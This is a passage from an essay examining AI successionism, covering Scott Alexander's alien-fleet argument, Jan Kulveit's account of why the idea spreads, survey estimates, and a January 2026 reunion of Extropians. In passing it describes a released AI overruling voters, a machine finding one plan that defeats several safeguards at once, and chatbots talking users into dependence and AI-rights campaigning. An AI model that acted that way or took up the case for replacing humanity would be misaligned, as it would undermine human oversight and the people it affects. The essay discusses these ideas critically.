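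The commentary has a better point about control. Nobody can divide up the future so exactly, and a utilitarian who had to choose between risking human extinction and accepting much less total happiness might take the risk. AI Frontiers imagines voters deciding to limit the power of AIs, and utilitarians inside a company then releasing an AI to overrule them. This is a fair warning about what the theory permits, but there is little evidence that anyone would do it. The commentary lists marriages and a shared house that connect people at AI companies to effective altruism, and concedes that perhaps none of these people endorse human extinction.

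It recommends Eigenism instead, a theory that weights our concern for others by how closely we are connected to them. This explains why a father may put his daughter before a stranger. Eigenism is less reliable as a defence of humanity, because a lonely man may feel more connected to the AI he talks to every night than to anyone in the next town.

### Alexander's alien fleet

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the risks of AI seriously, tries to say which successors he could accept. He begins with two stories. In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art we couldn't understand and remember us fondly, while humans stay on Earth or die out peacefully. In the other, an unconscious AI that makes paperclips kills everyone and erases every record of human history. He thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere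 in between, and that he could call it "catastrophic" or "basically fine" depending on the details.

He cares about details such as whether the machines are conscious, are separate individuals, and have art, philosophy and curiosity. He thinks a paperclip maker would study physics because physics is useful, but that music may be an accident of how human brains developed, in which case other minds could easily lack it.

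Many Extropians hoped to avoid the choice by merging with the machines, but Alexander does not expect this to work. He points out that surgeons could already implant guns in people's arms, but it would be a terrible idea. For about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Now the grandmaster adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for general intelligence to be over before people know how to rebuild their brains. His argument is persuasive about whether merging would keep humans competitive with AI, but it matters less to someone who wants a better memory for her own sake, just as people still enjoy playing chess.

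Alexander then supposes that the successors pass every test. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and more advanced than we are. He asks whether we should use a trick that could defeat them, if we had one, and bets that even Larry Page would say yes. He compares the charge of speciesism to calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

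The example separates the second and third premises, because the aliens' civilisation may be at least as valuable as ours and we would still be entitled to defend ourselves. Alexander concludes that rights to life, liberty and property take priority, and that he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace us by force. He adds that aliens who want to kill us can't be as superior as they think. His argument doesn't depend on this claim, because we would be entitled to resist them even if they were our moral superiors in every other respect.

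He ends by arguing that creating a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as creating one we could trust to decide humanity's fate. If he is right, a careful successionist needs alignment research as much as anyone else does. But aligning an AI is not quite the same as creating a good successor, since a machine that faithfully carried out a dictator's wishes would be aligned with the dictator but a terrible successor to everyone else.

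### Why the idea spreads, and how many people accept it

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, considers successionism false and dangerous, but in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* he mostly asks why people find it attractive. He writes that most people who build AI know the argument that it could be catastrophic, yet they work to make it more powerful. This creates an inner conflict, because almost nobody wants to see themselves as a villain. They may also be sad that machines will outdo them, afraid of extinction, anxious to be on the winning side and used to thinking of technology as progress. Successionism relieves all these tensions by letting them see themselves as heroes and the loss of humanity as a good outcome.

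According to Kulveit, people usually assemble such an ideology from existing ideas, such as contempt for human failings, opposition to prejudice, Moravec's mind children and the belief that history has a direction. Chatbots may now help spread some of these ideas. Users can become protective of a chatbot character that claims to be conscious, which gives them a reason to keep it running and pass on its opinions.

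The early history fits only part of this explanation. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest close to the arrival of human-level AI and among the people building it. But Moravec had developed his view by 1988, when robots could barely cross a room, and Yudkowsky's 1998 version offered little comfort, since he thought he and everyone he loved might die painfully. Kulveit's theory is therefore better at explaining why an old idea has found a new audience than why anyone first thought of it.

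It also can't show that the idea is false, as Kulveit acknowledges. People can believe something because it comforts them and still be right. The same kind of explanation could apply to the other side, since a person who warns of extinction can also see himself as a hero, and almost everyone has a motive to believe that humanity deserves to continue.

Kulveit does give some direct objections in an appendix. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that the likely forms are good. He argues that people could become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before deciding whether to hand over the world. He also warns that a machine's skill at persuading us is no sign of moral insight, since some versions of ChatGPT had already talked users into emotional dependence and into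 campaigning for AI rights.

Kulveit's most important objection is about legitimacy. Most humans want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wants machines to inherit it instead will probably have to use force or trickery. He adds that extinction would betray the ancestors who suffered to get us here. This argument is weaker, because our ancestors also wanted us to worship their gods and continue their feuds, and we don't usually think we owe them that.

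Nobody knows how many AI researchers accept replacement. Large surveys of the profession have asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but the answers don't show whether respondents would object to it. The closest available figures are estimates by Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher sometimes credited with coining the word "successionism". According to AI Frontiers, he estimates that about 5% of AI professionals accept extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because AI will be morally superior and the universe better off. If the groups don't overlap, the total is 15%. But these are one person's impressions, and he may notice successionism more often because he worries about it.

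The other evidence is anecdotal. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who calls people in the industry who would accept being surpassed or replaced the "cheerful apocalyptics". Torres cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who believe it would be good to wipe people out. Torres also mentions Faggella's symposium on worthy successors, held in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025, which Faggella says drew researchers from all the top Western laboratories. Torres concludes that such views are close to the mainstream, but researchers may have attended the symposium without sharing them.

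Some researchers may also hide what they think. AI Frontiers describes an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI who expressed successionist opinions online and soon announced that he no longer worked there because of his posts. A survey would therefore need to be anonymous. It would also need to ask about particular cases, because two researchers might both answer "yes" to a general question about replacement when one would be content for people to have no children and leave the world to kind machines, and the other would let the machines kill us.

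### The reunion of January 2026

When More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online in January 2026, they disagreed mainly about the danger of AI. According to Mindplex, none of the four argued that machines should replace humanity. More's case for AI and Yudkowsky's case against it both started from the lives of people alive now. That is much closer to Paul Hughes's position in the 1998 argument than to Yudkowsky's at the time.

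The others favoured what engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect safeguards each catch failures that the others miss. If each of five safeguards stops 90% of failures and they work independently, only one failure in 100,000 gets past them all. Yudkowsky wanted much more certainty than that model can provide. His argument is stronger if the safeguards are not independent. If a machine were clever enough to find one plan that defeats all five, they would protect no better than a single safeguard, and the machine would succeed one time in ten.

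Vita-More questioned whether alignment was a sensible goal at all. She said the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades, and yet "We're not aligned." Human societies do manage with a great deal of disagreement, partly because people are roughly equal in power and have similar basic needs. None of the four could have killed the other three without consequences, and all of them needed food, company and somewhere to live. A superintelligence might be more powerful than people and might not share their needs.

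The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in a recorded commentary that people will come to treat AIs as conscious whether or not anyone proves they are. Giulio Prisco, who hopes for peaceful coexistence, found this encouraging. The prediction would be less encouraging if people were choosing a successor to humanity, because they might approve one that felt nothing.

Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. At the reunion he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He said he would count it a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war. In *The Plan to Singularity* he had wanted to be ready to evade any regulation of AI, and had considered moving the project to Australia or, if necessary, China.
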